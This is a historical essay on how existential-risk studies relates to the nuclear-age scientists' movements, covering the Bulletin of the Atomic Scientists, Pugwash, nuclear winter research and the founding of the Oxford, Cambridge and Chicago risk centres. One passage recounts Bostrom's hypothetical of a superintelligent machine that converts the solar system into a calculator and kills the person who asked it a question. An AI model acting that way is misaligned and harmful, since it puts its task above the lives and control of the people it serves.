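# What existential-risk studies inherited from the nuclear-age scientists' movements

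## What were the nuclear-age scientists' movements, and what is existential-risk studies?

The scientists' movement consists of the organisations through which scientists have campaigned, advised governments and published on nuclear danger since 1945. Many of its founders had helped to build the atomic bomb. Existential-risk studies is a younger academic field that covers any danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, including nuclear war. Its members usually date it from a paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002.

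Almost sixty years separate the nuclear-age scientists' movements from existential-risk studies, and the field's own historians have described its origins in two ways. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits the true foundation of the subject to scientists and philosophers who worked during and just after the Second World War. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) places the same people in a "prehistory" and dates the field itself to 2002. SJ Beard co-wrote both. The accounts are compatible, since a subject can begin before it becomes a discipline, but they create different expectations about how much the later researchers took from the earlier ones.

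### The organisations, 1945 to 1983

The movement began at the University of Chicago, where scientists working for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Much of the work then moved to Los Alamos in New Mexico, and some of those who stayed behind began to consider its consequences. In a June 1945 report to the Secretary of War, a Chicago committee under James Franck predicted an arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The government went ahead with the attack, and one day after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to UChicago News, the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues met to discuss how to inform the public.

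By September they had formed a group, and in December 1945 they published the first issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, then a mimeographed newsletter. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017), names Eugene Rabinowitch, John Simpson and Hyman Goldsmith among the founders. The Bulletin, which soon dropped "of Chicago" from its name, says its two original missions were to urge fellow scientists to help shape policy and to help the public understand what the bombings meant. In 1947 it became a magazine with the Doomsday Clock on its cover, a clock face on which midnight stands for catastrophe.

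Other Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945. They wanted international control of atomic energy, its use for peaceful purposes only, and freedom for scientific research. The group became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in early 1946 to broaden its support, according to its *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945*. FAS's *Our History* puts its membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948. In the same account, FAS credits itself with a large part in passing the McMahon Act, which kept the American nuclear arsenal under civilian rather than military control.

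The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists followed in mid-1946, with Albert Einstein as chairman. It existed to spread information about atomic energy and to raise money for other groups doing the same, according to SNAC's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*, an entry in an online catalogue of archives. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported that the committee's members met in Princeton that November to open a $1,000,000 fundraising campaign. In a 1947 fundraising letter for the committee, Einstein wrote that "there is no secret and there is no defense", and that only an aroused public could bring the new weapon under control.

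The committee dissolved in September 1951, by which time the scientists had lost much of their early energy. In *Kennette Benedict's Interview* for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, says that around 1949 or 1950 many of the scientists found the campaign was full-time work and wanted to return to their laboratories.

The hydrogen bomb prompted scientists to organise again. In 1955 Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the geneticist Hermann Muller and other scientists issued the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned that a war fought with such bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started in 1957 so that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk to one another. Szilard set up the Council for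 a Livable World in Washington in 1962 to lobby senators and help elect sympathetic ones. Students and faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969. Their concerns extended beyond the bomb to the misuse of scientific and technical knowledge in general, which they believed had become a threat to human existence.

The nuclear-winter campaign of 1983 was a publicity effort by a handful of researchers rather than a new organisation. Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight, cool the Earth and cause famine. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled it in a paper for the journal *Science*, but Sagan publicised the finding before the paper appeared, in a 30 October cover story for *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. He and the biologist Paul Ehrlich then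 organised a two-day conference and co-wrote a book on the biological effects.

These bodies aimed at different audiences. Beard and Bronson contrast the Bulletin with the federation. The Bulletin's founders stayed in Chicago and wrote for citizens because they believed that education would create public pressure, which would make politicians responsible. The federation took an office in Washington to be near the people whose decisions it hoped to influence. Benedict also includes Szilard's council, writing that the Bulletin supplied ideas and public discussion, the federation supplied policy papers, and the council worked on elections.

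The Bulletin and the federation differed more in their work than in their people. Rachel Bronson, Benedict's successor at the Bulletin, told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history collection, that many of the same scientists had founded both. The federation also tried to reach the public. It put together *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays that came out in early 1946 and sold more than 100,000 copies, according to *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* in Teaching Social Studies.

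The mass peace movement was distinct from the scientists' groups, which based their claim to attention on expert knowledge. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a large pressure group, relied on the number of its supporters, and the smaller Committee of 100 relied on civil disobedience. In the United States, Martin Luther King and other civil-rights leaders tied nuclear disarmament to racial equality. Indigenous peoples resisted the test sites and uranium mines on their land. Russell worked in both movements, helping to found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Committee of 100 as well as Pugwash. He justified civil disobedience partly on the tactical ground that newspapers had grown used to the campaign's ordinary activities but were sure to report arrests and sit-ins.

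### The field that began in 2002

Before Bostrom, other writers had surveyed the ways the world might end. Isaac Asimov published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979, and the philosopher John Leslie defended at length an argument that humanity's end is probably nearer than people suppose. According to Beard and Torres, Bostrom's contribution in 2002 was to treat all the dangers as one class, defined by what humanity stood to lose. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

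The less familiar second half of that definition covers more than extinction. Humanity would also lose its potential in a collapse from which nobody could ever rebuild, or if development permanently halted while everyone stayed alive. Bostrom sorted the possibilities into four kinds of outcome. In "bangs", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In "crunches", human life continues but can never develop into what he called posthumanity, a condition beyond present biological limits. In "shrieks", posthumanity arrives in an extremely narrow and disappointing form. In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything worth valuing.

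A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. There is no agreed threshold for how great the harm must be. Beard and Torres collect several definitions, including serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, significant harm to all or a large part of the world's population, and an event that would kill about 10% of people (roughly 780 million of the 7.8 billion alive when they wrote) or do comparable damage. The term overlaps with existential risk but does not mean the same thing. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe by any of these definitions, but not an existential one by Bostrom's. The signers of the 1955 manifesto had no reason to care about that distinction, whereas for Bostrom it decides what matters most.

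In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed redefining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. They thought Bostrom's wording handled some cases badly, such as a world dictatorship that oppresses everyone for a time and then falls. Others have switched to plainer terms like "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse", or to the looser "global catastrophic risk".

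Institutions came within a few years of the paper:

- Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024.
- Seth Baum, a risk researcher, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge dates from 2012.
- The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014.
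- The University of Chicago, where the Bulletin began, now has an Existential Risk Laboratory.

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves". The first, which began with Bostrom, rested on transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and on the total view in ethics, which holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would otherwise not exist. The second grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It brought in most of the field's money, along with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. The third wave, which showed early signs in a 2014 paper, drew on disaster studies,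 environmental science and public policy. Its members ask why societies are vulnerable as well as what might strike them, and they do not expect to agree on one ethical theory. Beard and Torres warn that the waves overlap and that many scholars have belonged to more than one. Both also work in the field, and they count Torres's own work in the third wave, so their scheme is partly an argument about where the field should go.

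### Three grades of evidence for inheritance

Atomic scientists of 1946 and existential-risk researchers of 2016 sound alike. Three kinds of evidence could support the comparison, and they differ greatly in strength.

Direct descent means that the same people or institutions appear in both the nuclear-age movements and existential-risk studies. The Bulletin, which Manhattan Project scientists founded and which still publishes, is an example. Bronson, while its president, co-wrote with Beard the opening chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), an introduction to the field. The link is clear, but it dates from two decades after Bostrom's paper, so it doesn't show what Bostrom had taken from the Bulletin when he wrote it.

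Acknowledged borrowing means that later authors cite earlier ones as their model. Beard and Bronson end their chapter by drawing lessons for present researchers from the people they call the pioneers. They say researchers should model disasters that are too dangerous to wait for and observe, as the nuclear-winter scientists did, and should work across political divides, as Pugwash did.

Beard and Torres write that early existential-risk scholars largely fell back on the method of the concerned scientists before them, which was to take one danger at a time, trace the chain from cause to catastrophe, and look for a link to cut. For nuclear winter, the chain runs from war to firestorms to soot to famine. Beard and Torres find the same approach in Leslie and Bostrom, but they do not show either man naming the nuclear scientists as its source. Their retrospective account is weaker evidence of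 inheritance than a citation from the time would be. Any inheritance is also limited to part of the field, because the third wave has largely rejected this method as too simple for risks that arise from many interacting causes.

A resemblance is a likeness with no evidence that one movement passed it to the other. Benedict says Szilard chose the Senate because he thought treaties were the best hope of controlling nuclear weapons, and a treaty needs the votes of only two-thirds of the senators. Effective altruists later made a formal test of where effort achieves the most, asking how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. Szilard would probably have liked the test, but Beard and Torres trace it to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and effective altruism's concern with doing the most good to the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, without naming Szilard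 as a source of either.

Some resemblances between the nuclear-age movements and existential-risk studies may come from a common earlier source. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, three decades before the Bulletin existed, and he had already called for a scientific study of the future. Beard and Torres report that early reading of speculative fiction strongly influenced many existential-risk scholars. Such a scholar could therefore write much like a Bulletin editor of the 1940s without having read the Bulletin.

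## Which people and institutions link the two?

Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, chairs the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, the expert panel that sets the Doomsday Clock. He also founded the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), on the campus where the Bulletin began. Most other existential-risk centres have weaker links to the atomic scientists' organisations, and the people who did most to start the field came from outside those organisations.

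### Chicago

In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts an online programme about the risk of human extinction from AI, Holz explained why Chicago needed a second organisation. The Bulletin has offices in the university's public policy school, but it has no formal connection with the university and is not a research unit. When students told Holz they wanted to learn about these dangers and make a difference, he had nothing to offer them. He added that existential risk had no real research community, no journal and no undergraduate major. This understates the work at Cambridge and Oxford, where researchers had been publishing for years, but it probably describes what a Chicago student could find.

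XLab runs an undergraduate class called "Are We Doomed?" and a summer research programme. Holz says in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that more than 100 students have taken part in the programme since 2022. Some XLab students are trying to improve models of nuclear winter. In July 2025 XLab brought Nobel laureates and nuclear specialists to the campus for the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the closest parallels in the later field to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. The participants produced recommendations, which Holz and his colleagues have since presented at the United Nations.

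XLab descends directly from the nuclear-age scientists' movements, and Holz himself starts its story with the worried scientists of 1945. But this link came very late, as the summer programme began twenty years after Bostrom's paper. XLab takes its name from Bostrom's vocabulary and gets some of its money from the Future of Life Institute. Holz set up beside the Bulletin a kind of research centre that the newer field had already developed, so XLab doesn't show how that field began.

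The Bulletin had been moving towards the newer field for some time. In 2007 its board formally began to consider climate change when setting the Clock, and it later added disruptive technologies, as Beard and Bronson recount. In *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list the Bulletin among the organisations that have widened their scope to include more kinds of global catastrophic risk. Researchers at the Cambridge centre endorsed the board's 2020 decision to move the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight.

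### Cambridge

The Cambridge link is older and comes from the friendship between Martin Rees and Joseph Rotblat. Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, told the Academy of Achievement, an American non-profit that interviews prominent people, that he was "quite involved" in Pugwash in the 1980s and belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Through that work he came to know several physicists who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and then tried to control it, among them Rotblat, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf. Prospect's profile of Rees, *Cosmic man* (2010), calls Rotblat his "late friend". By 2020 Rees was a patron of British Pugwash, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Video on Sir Joseph Rotblat and Pugwash* (2020).

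In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees covered biological weapons, AI, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments as well as nuclear war, and gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. He was more explicit about what he owed to Rotblat in a memorial lecture three years later, printed as *Dark Material* (Rees, 2006). There he tells how Rotblat left the bomb project, encouraged Russell to prepare the 1955 manifesto and attended almost all of some 300 Pugwash meetings. He then says the new century's dangers are more complex than those of the nuclear age, and calls for "latter-day counterparts of Jo Rotblat" among biologists, computer experts and environmentalists as well as physicists.

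Rees openly acknowledged his borrowing by naming his model and saying what he admired in him. Six years later he helped found a centre for the dangers he had described. He had also spent years in Pugwash, so the link is one of direct descent as well as borrowing.

In the 2006 lecture, Rees also says that some experiments could now have global effects if they went wrong, and that "we confront what some people call 'existential risks'". He knew the term but still attributed it to others. He got his sense of duty from Pugwash and, presumably, his vocabulary from Bostrom or from people who had read Bostrom. He did not adopt all of the atomic scientists' ideas, and thought the Doomsday Clock was a poor metaphor for dangers that might not arrive as one sudden worldwide catastrophe. He repeated the point in a lecture for the Ditchley Foundation (2008), even while calling the new perils "as grave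 as the bomb".

Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Huw Price, a philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype. Neither Price nor Tallinn was known for work on nuclear weapons. Price described the centre's origins in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a 2013 New York Times essay. He had shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease.

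The founders' public statements were broader. Gizmodo quoted Rees as saying that the threats were growing and got surprisingly little attention. It also quoted Tallinn's talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by an institute that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Tallinn said that individuals and small groups with powerful technologies increasingly determine the future, and that society is "quite incompetent" at predicting and handling the consequences.

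The Cambridge centre grew out of at least two groups, Pugwash and the circle around Yudkowsky, which agreed on more than one might expect. Rees told Physics Today in 2026 that you can detect someone building a nuclear weapon, whereas one person alone in a laboratory can create a pathogen. Rees brought Rotblat's example to Cambridge, but he could not simply apply Rotblat's method to this kind of threat, because there is nobody to invite to a Pugwash meeting when the danger is a lone biologist.

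### Two American institutes

The founders of the Future of Life Institute include Tallinn and the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. The institute has campaigned on nuclear weapons in ways similar to those of the atomic scientists. In 2017 it gathered signatures from more than 3,000 scientists in support of United Nations negotiations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 1958 Linus Pauling, a chemist who had served on Einstein's Emergency Committee, took a petition against nuclear testing to the United Nations, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The similarity doesn't establish that Pauling influenced the institute's campaign unless there is evidence that Tegmark and his colleagues had him in mind.

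Also in 2017, the institute gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Arkhipov had died in 1998, and his story remained largely unknown until 2002, according to Beard and Bronson, so few Cold War campaigners could have taken him as an example. The award shows that the institute looks to the nuclear age for its heroes, but it isn't evidence of a link to the scientists' movement, because Arkhipov never belonged to it. The 2022 award is better evidence, because it went to eight people who had developed or publicised the theory of nuclear winter, including Carl Sagan and Richard Turco, who named the theory. By honouring them, the institute presented the scientists of 1983 as people to follow and acknowledged a debt to them.

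Cosmology may explain part of the likeness. Rees, Holz, Tegmark and Aguirre have all worked in it, and Sagan was an astronomer. Holz told Physics Today that physicists have a moral responsibility to engage with the catastrophic risks that science creates, a view that could have appeared in a Bulletin editorial in 1946. He added that knowing the size and age of the universe predisposes cosmologists to see the big picture and humanity's fragility.

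Rees had made a similar point in the Rotblat lecture. He said that the Sun is less than halfway through its life, and that any creatures that watch it die will be as different from humans as humans are from bacteria. This makes him worry more about what happens here and now, rather than making the present seem small. Someone could come to existential risk through this reasoning without having heard of Pugwash, but Rees came to it through both cosmology and Pugwash. For Tegmark and Aguirre, the route through cosmology is easier to document than any early connection with the atomic scientists.

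The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute shares a subject with the older movement. In 2013 its founder, Seth Baum, and two colleagues, Anthony Barrett and Kelly Hostetler, published a study of how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistaking a false alarm for an attack. Baum has also written for the Bulletin, so he and the movement have some readers in common, but these links don't make the institute a descendant of the movement.

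### Oxford and the transhumanists

The Future of Humanity Institute did more than any other centre to shape the early field, and its links to the atomic scientists are the hardest to find. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits the institute with having "brought us the concept of existential risk", but Bostrom had published the concept before he set the institute up.

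Bostrom trained in philosophy and computer science. In the 1990s he joined the email discussions of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists who looked forward to much longer lives, enhanced minds and settlement in space. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which started the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk appeared in that journal, where a regular reader of the Bulletin would have had little reason to come across it.

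Beard and Torres explain how transhumanists, who were hopeful about technology, began a field devoted to catastrophe. Transhumanists wanted gene editing, nanotechnology and machine superintelligence because these might free people from ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human brain. But the same technologies could help someone make a deadlier pathogen, or could produce a machine that destroyed its makers. As transhumanists thought harder about the benefits in the late 1990s, they saw the harms more clearly. They could not reach their goal without these technologies, so they needed a way to develop them safely.

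The atomic scientists wanted to control a weapon that already existed. Many of them also had high hopes for peaceful atomic energy, so like the transhumanists, they wanted to keep the benefits of a discovery while avoiding its dangers. But the transhumanists, unlike anyone at the Bulletin in 1945, were also trying to protect a posthuman future. They hoped for a change in human nature itself and considered failure to achieve it a catastrophe.

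Yudkowsky, a fellow transhumanist in the same circles, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger from superintelligent AI. His influence on Bostrom is well documented. In 2002, at the very start of the field, Bostrom imagined people telling a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Beard and Torres identify this worry as an echo of Yudkowsky's ideas.

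Another source was John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), in which he defends the doomsday argument, devised by the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that you are a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If the final total is 200 billion, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two. If the total is 100 trillion, your chance is one in a thousand. Because you are among the first 100 billion, your odds for the smaller total over the larger should rise by a factor of 500. An early end to humanity then looks more likely than before.

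Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on reasoning of this kind. Beard and Torres report that existential-risk researchers widely accept such arguments and that outsiders are generally sceptical. The argument needs no information about missiles or soot, and it does not draw on the atomic scientists' method of arguing from arsenals and treaties.

Beard and Torres name no founder of the Oxford institute who had served in Pugwash, the federation or the Bulletin. The omission proves little, because they were writing a history of ideas, not tracing careers. They say a few "concerned scientists" became full members of the new field, most notably Eric Drexler, who later worked at the Oxford institute. But they apply that term to anyone who raised the alarm about a scientific danger, and Drexler's subject was nanotechnology.

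The nearest thing to a personal link is the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Rees wrote the foreword. Joseph Cirincione, an arms-control specialist, wrote the chapter on nuclear war. That year he became president of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that pays for work against nuclear weapons. But the book appeared six years after the founding paper, and a foreword and a chapter are far from showing that the field descended from the scientists' movements.

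The two groups have since drawn closer. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear specialist on the board that sets the Clock, endorsed the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. He called their case "compelling". When Shapira pointed this out to Holz, Holz agreed that governments had to act and said the board's statement was consistent with this, although he considers nuclear, biological and climate dangers as serious as those from AI.

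### Who paid

The scientists' movement relied at first on private donations. Einstein's committee appealed to the public, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first Pugwash conference, held in the Nova Scotia village that gave the series its name. Later, large American foundations such as the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation funded much of the nongovernmental research on nuclear policy. Their money came from steel and insurance fortunes made by men long dead, and professional staff decided how to spend it.

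The existential-risk centres have relied more on living donors who made their money in computing. Tallinn helped to found two of the centres and also gave money to the field. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplied most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker closest to effective altruism. Donors like these often hold strong views about which dangers matter, as Eaton did. He and Tallinn are more like each other than either is like a foundation's grants committee.

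The two fields' funders partly overlap. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose money came from an investor, supported the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, and the Future of Life Institute added a grant, as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge. Effective altruists have supported the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control organisation, according to Beard and Torres. The MacArthur Foundation withdrew from nuclear work in the early 2020s, which must have made the newer donors more important to nuclear researchers.

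The field depends on a small group of donors, and Beard and Torres suspect that some researchers have kept quiet about their criticisms of effective altruism, or of their own field, for fear of losing funding. They give no examples. If they are right, the published record may make the field look more united behind its donors' views than it is.

### Two accounts of the origin

Beard and Bronson say the field's "true foundation" lies with the wartime and post-war scientists, but they are comparing those scientists with novelists, not with Bostrom. The claim ends a passage about Mary Shelley, Samuel Butler, H. G. Wells and Isaac Asimov. Beard and Bronson say that because such writers often point to the science behind their stories, the scientists have the better claim to be founders. The claim therefore challenges the date of 2002 less directly than it seems to out of context.

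Later in the same chapter, Beard and Bronson describe how an academic discipline gradually formed around *Our Final Century* and the new institutes. They write that many of these centres began from the view that humanity needed transformative technologies to reach a safer and better future, provided that someone could work out how to develop them safely. Beard and Torres describe the same origin, but this chapter does not use the word "transhumanism". Even Bronson, who was running the Bulletin at the time, did not claim that the new centres had grown out of it.

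All these historians have a stake in this history. Bronson had reason to place the Bulletin near the field's origins, and the chapter appeared in a volume that Rees co-edited. Torres is a prominent critic of transhumanism and longtermism, and has reason to stress how much the field owes to them. Beard worked at the Cambridge centre, where the two traditions met. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, also at Cambridge, start their own short account in 2003, with Rees's book and the Oxford institute.

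The founders' careers support Beard and Torres on who started the field. If the scientists' movement had founded existential-risk studies, its members or their students should appear at the beginning. Rees is the only one who comes close, with a book a year after Bostrom's paper and a centre nine years after that. Beard and Bronson have the better case about the subject itself, because large numbers of scientists began to treat human self-destruction as a practical problem only after 1945. Without Pugwash, Bostrom would very likely have written much the same paper and opened much the same institute, but the Cambridge centre would have lacked Rees, the founder who had learned from Rotblat what a worried scientist ought to do.

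## How did the bomb become a threat to the whole species?

The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of 15,000 tons of TNT, which was enough to wreck one city and leave the next untouched. For a nuclear war to threaten everyone, something the bombs release has to reach people who live nowhere near a target. Scientists proposed radioactive dust in the 1950s and smoke in the 1980s. (Physicists on the wartime project had also wondered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they soon dismissed the idea.)

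### Dust

A bomb that goes off near the ground sucks up earth and pulverised buildings and mixes them with radioactive material. The heavier particles fall nearby within about a day, while the finest can circle the world before they come down. This fallout can kill quickly through radiation sickness or slowly through cancer.

Hermann Muller, the geneticist who signed the 1955 manifesto, also recognized that radiation from a war could injure people born long after it ended. In the 1920s he had shown that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1946. If radiation damages the cells that make eggs and sperm, parents can pass the damage on. Beard and Bronson credit Muller with promoting the idea that radioactive contamination could be catastrophic. His experiments explained how radiation does hereditary harm, but they could not establish how much radiation a war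 would spread or whether it would be enough to endanger the species.

In February 1950, less than a month after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Leo Szilard argued on the *University of Chicago Round Table*, a radio discussion programme, that someone could deliberately design such weapons to wipe out humanity. A hydrogen bomb releases a flood of neutrons. If its makers surround it with ordinary cobalt, the neutrons turn some of the metal into cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating gamma rays and loses half its radioactivity about every five years. The radioactive dust would therefore stay dangerous long enough to spread around the world. With enough of these bombs, a country could kill everyone on Earth, including its own people.

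Szilard described the cobalt bomb to make listeners understand that physics would soon set no limit on how many people a weapon could kill. He did not want anyone to build it. But his argument covered only a weapon designed to kill without limit, so it gave little indication of what an ordinary nuclear war would do. The idea persisted in fiction. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove*, which Beard and Torres list among the notable stories of scientific catastrophe, both rely on cobalt bombs.

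By 1955 it seemed that hydrogen bombs could threaten the whole species without being designed to. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen-bomb test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of the crew died. Russell, Einstein and their co-signers cited the fishermen in their manifesto and wrote that the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race".

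The experts were unanimous only in saying that extinction was possible. The signers admitted that nobody knew how widely the radioactive particles would spread, and they tied the fear of universal death to a war in which many bombs were used. They claimed that nobody could rule out extinction, which is much easier to defend than a prediction that it would happen.

The fear of fallout also shaped the environmental movement. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson named chemical pollution, along with possible human extinction by nuclear war, as the central problem of the age. She warned that some chemicals could reach the germ cells and alter heredity, the same kind of harm Muller had found that radiation caused.

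### Smoke

The second mechanism drew partly on research into the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up so much dust that plants could no longer get enough sunlight. Most earth scientists then distrusted explanations of this kind. According to Beard and Torres, the dominant view since at least the 1850s had been that global catastrophes do not happen, and that mass extinctions only seem to appear in the fossil record because it is incomplete.

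The Alvarez hypothesis, that an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs, showed nuclear researchers how one event could darken the whole planet. Beard and Torres say it helped to prompt the work on nuclear winter, and several of the scientists who would publish with Carl Sagan in 1983 had already modelled the asteroid's dust cloud. The hypothesis was still in dispute in 1983, so it offered a plausible mechanism more than an agreed precedent. Most scientists accepted it only after 1990, when researchers recognised a huge buried crater at Chicxulub in Mexico as the impact site. By the time Bostrom wrote in 2002, sudden global catastrophe was an accepted scientific idea.

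In a nuclear winter, soot would cause most of the darkness, and its effect depends on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But if a fire is intense enough to drive soot into the stratosphere, where there is almost no rain and the air mixes slowly, it can stay for years. Most of the deaths could then come from hunger in countries that no bomb had hit.

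Sagan, Richard Turco and their three colleagues estimated the climate effects of nuclear war in *Science* in December 1983. Their main scenario was a war with a total explosive force of 5,000 megatons, or 5 billion tons of TNT. Within a week or two, smoke and dust surrounded much of the globe. In many of their simulations of wars on this scale, average light fell to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15°C and −25°C. In another scenario, only 100 megatons fell on city centres, but land temperatures stayed below freezing for months. That result was especially alarming because it meant a country could ruin the climate with a small part of its arsenal.

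The nuclear-winter model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air, so it could not represent winds that carry warmth inland from the sea. The coldest temperatures it predicted therefore applied at best to the middle of continents. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and other biologists concluded that they could not exclude human extinction. Sagan went further in *Parade*, writing that the population would fall to prehistoric levels or lower and that extinction seemed a real possibility.

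Other researchers soon built three-dimensional models with oceans and seasons, and these produced less cooling. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic conclusions were now vanishingly unlikely. They still expected serious damage to farming around the world. This first round of criticism therefore weakened the claim about extinction much more than the claim about famine.

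### From one danger to a class

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed nuclear war among the "bangs", alongside asteroid impacts, engineered diseases and badly designed superintelligence. He counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk as long as we cannot be sure that it wouldn't exterminate humanity. The signers of 1955 and the biologists of 1983 had reasoned in much the same way, although the likeness alone does not show that Bostrom learned it from them. He excluded a war between India and Pakistan because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. Once nuclear war was grouped with other existential risks, researchers could rank it against them, and it often ranked low.

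Early existential-risk researchers kept the atomic scientists' method of studying one danger at a time. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", after the medical word for the study of causes. The 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* sorts dangers by whether they come from nature, unintended consequences or hostile acts. This gave the young field a clear programme, in which specialists could each work on the danger they knew, such as volcanoes or viruses.

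Beard and Torres find the method too simple for many disasters. They also point out that the earlier scientists often opposed measures to limit the damage, such as civil defence and famine relief. Some reasonably doubted these measures would work, and some feared that people who felt protected would do less to prevent a war. Beard and Torres think this opposition made sense for a campaign but unnecessarily narrowed the study of risk. Researchers who focus on what triggers a disaster can easily neglect who will have food afterwards.

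The best-known alternative to the atomic scientists' method came from Cambridge in 2018. Shahar Avin and five colleagues, including Martin Rees, who admired Rotblat, proposed asking three questions about any catastrophe: which vital system fails, how the failure spreads across the world, and why nobody prevents or contains it. In a nuclear winter, food production fails, and soot spreads the failure through the air. The third question covers factors that an atmospheric model leaves out, such as trade, trust between governments and the quality of institutions.

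Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who study disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, borrowed from disaster research to separate the hazard that strikes a society from the society's vulnerability and exposure to it. They argued that a hazard that could not kill everyone by itself might still lead to an existential catastrophe, since even small shocks have brought down fragile civilisations. On this view, estimating how much a nuclear war would cool the planet is not enough to establish whether it is an existential risk.

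Systems thinking wasn't new either. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used the first global systems models to study population, pollution and resources together. The later critics of the etiological approach were closer to this environmental tradition than to that of the atomic scientists.

### Where the extinction claim stands

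Interest in nuclear winter declined as the Cold War ended and returned when researchers simulated it with modern climate models. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel prepared with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), reviews the results. After a large nuclear war, cooling would begin within weeks, affect both hemispheres and reach its worst two or three years later. The world stores roughly nine months' supply of food, so without new production or strict rationing, the stores would run out well before the coldest period.

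The recent work is also directly linked to the older campaign through Owen Toon, who was one of Sagan's co-authors in 1983 and co-wrote the 2019 climate study on which much of that work depends. Open Philanthropy helped pay for this revival, so money from effective altruists supported a scientist from the older campaign in studying the same question.

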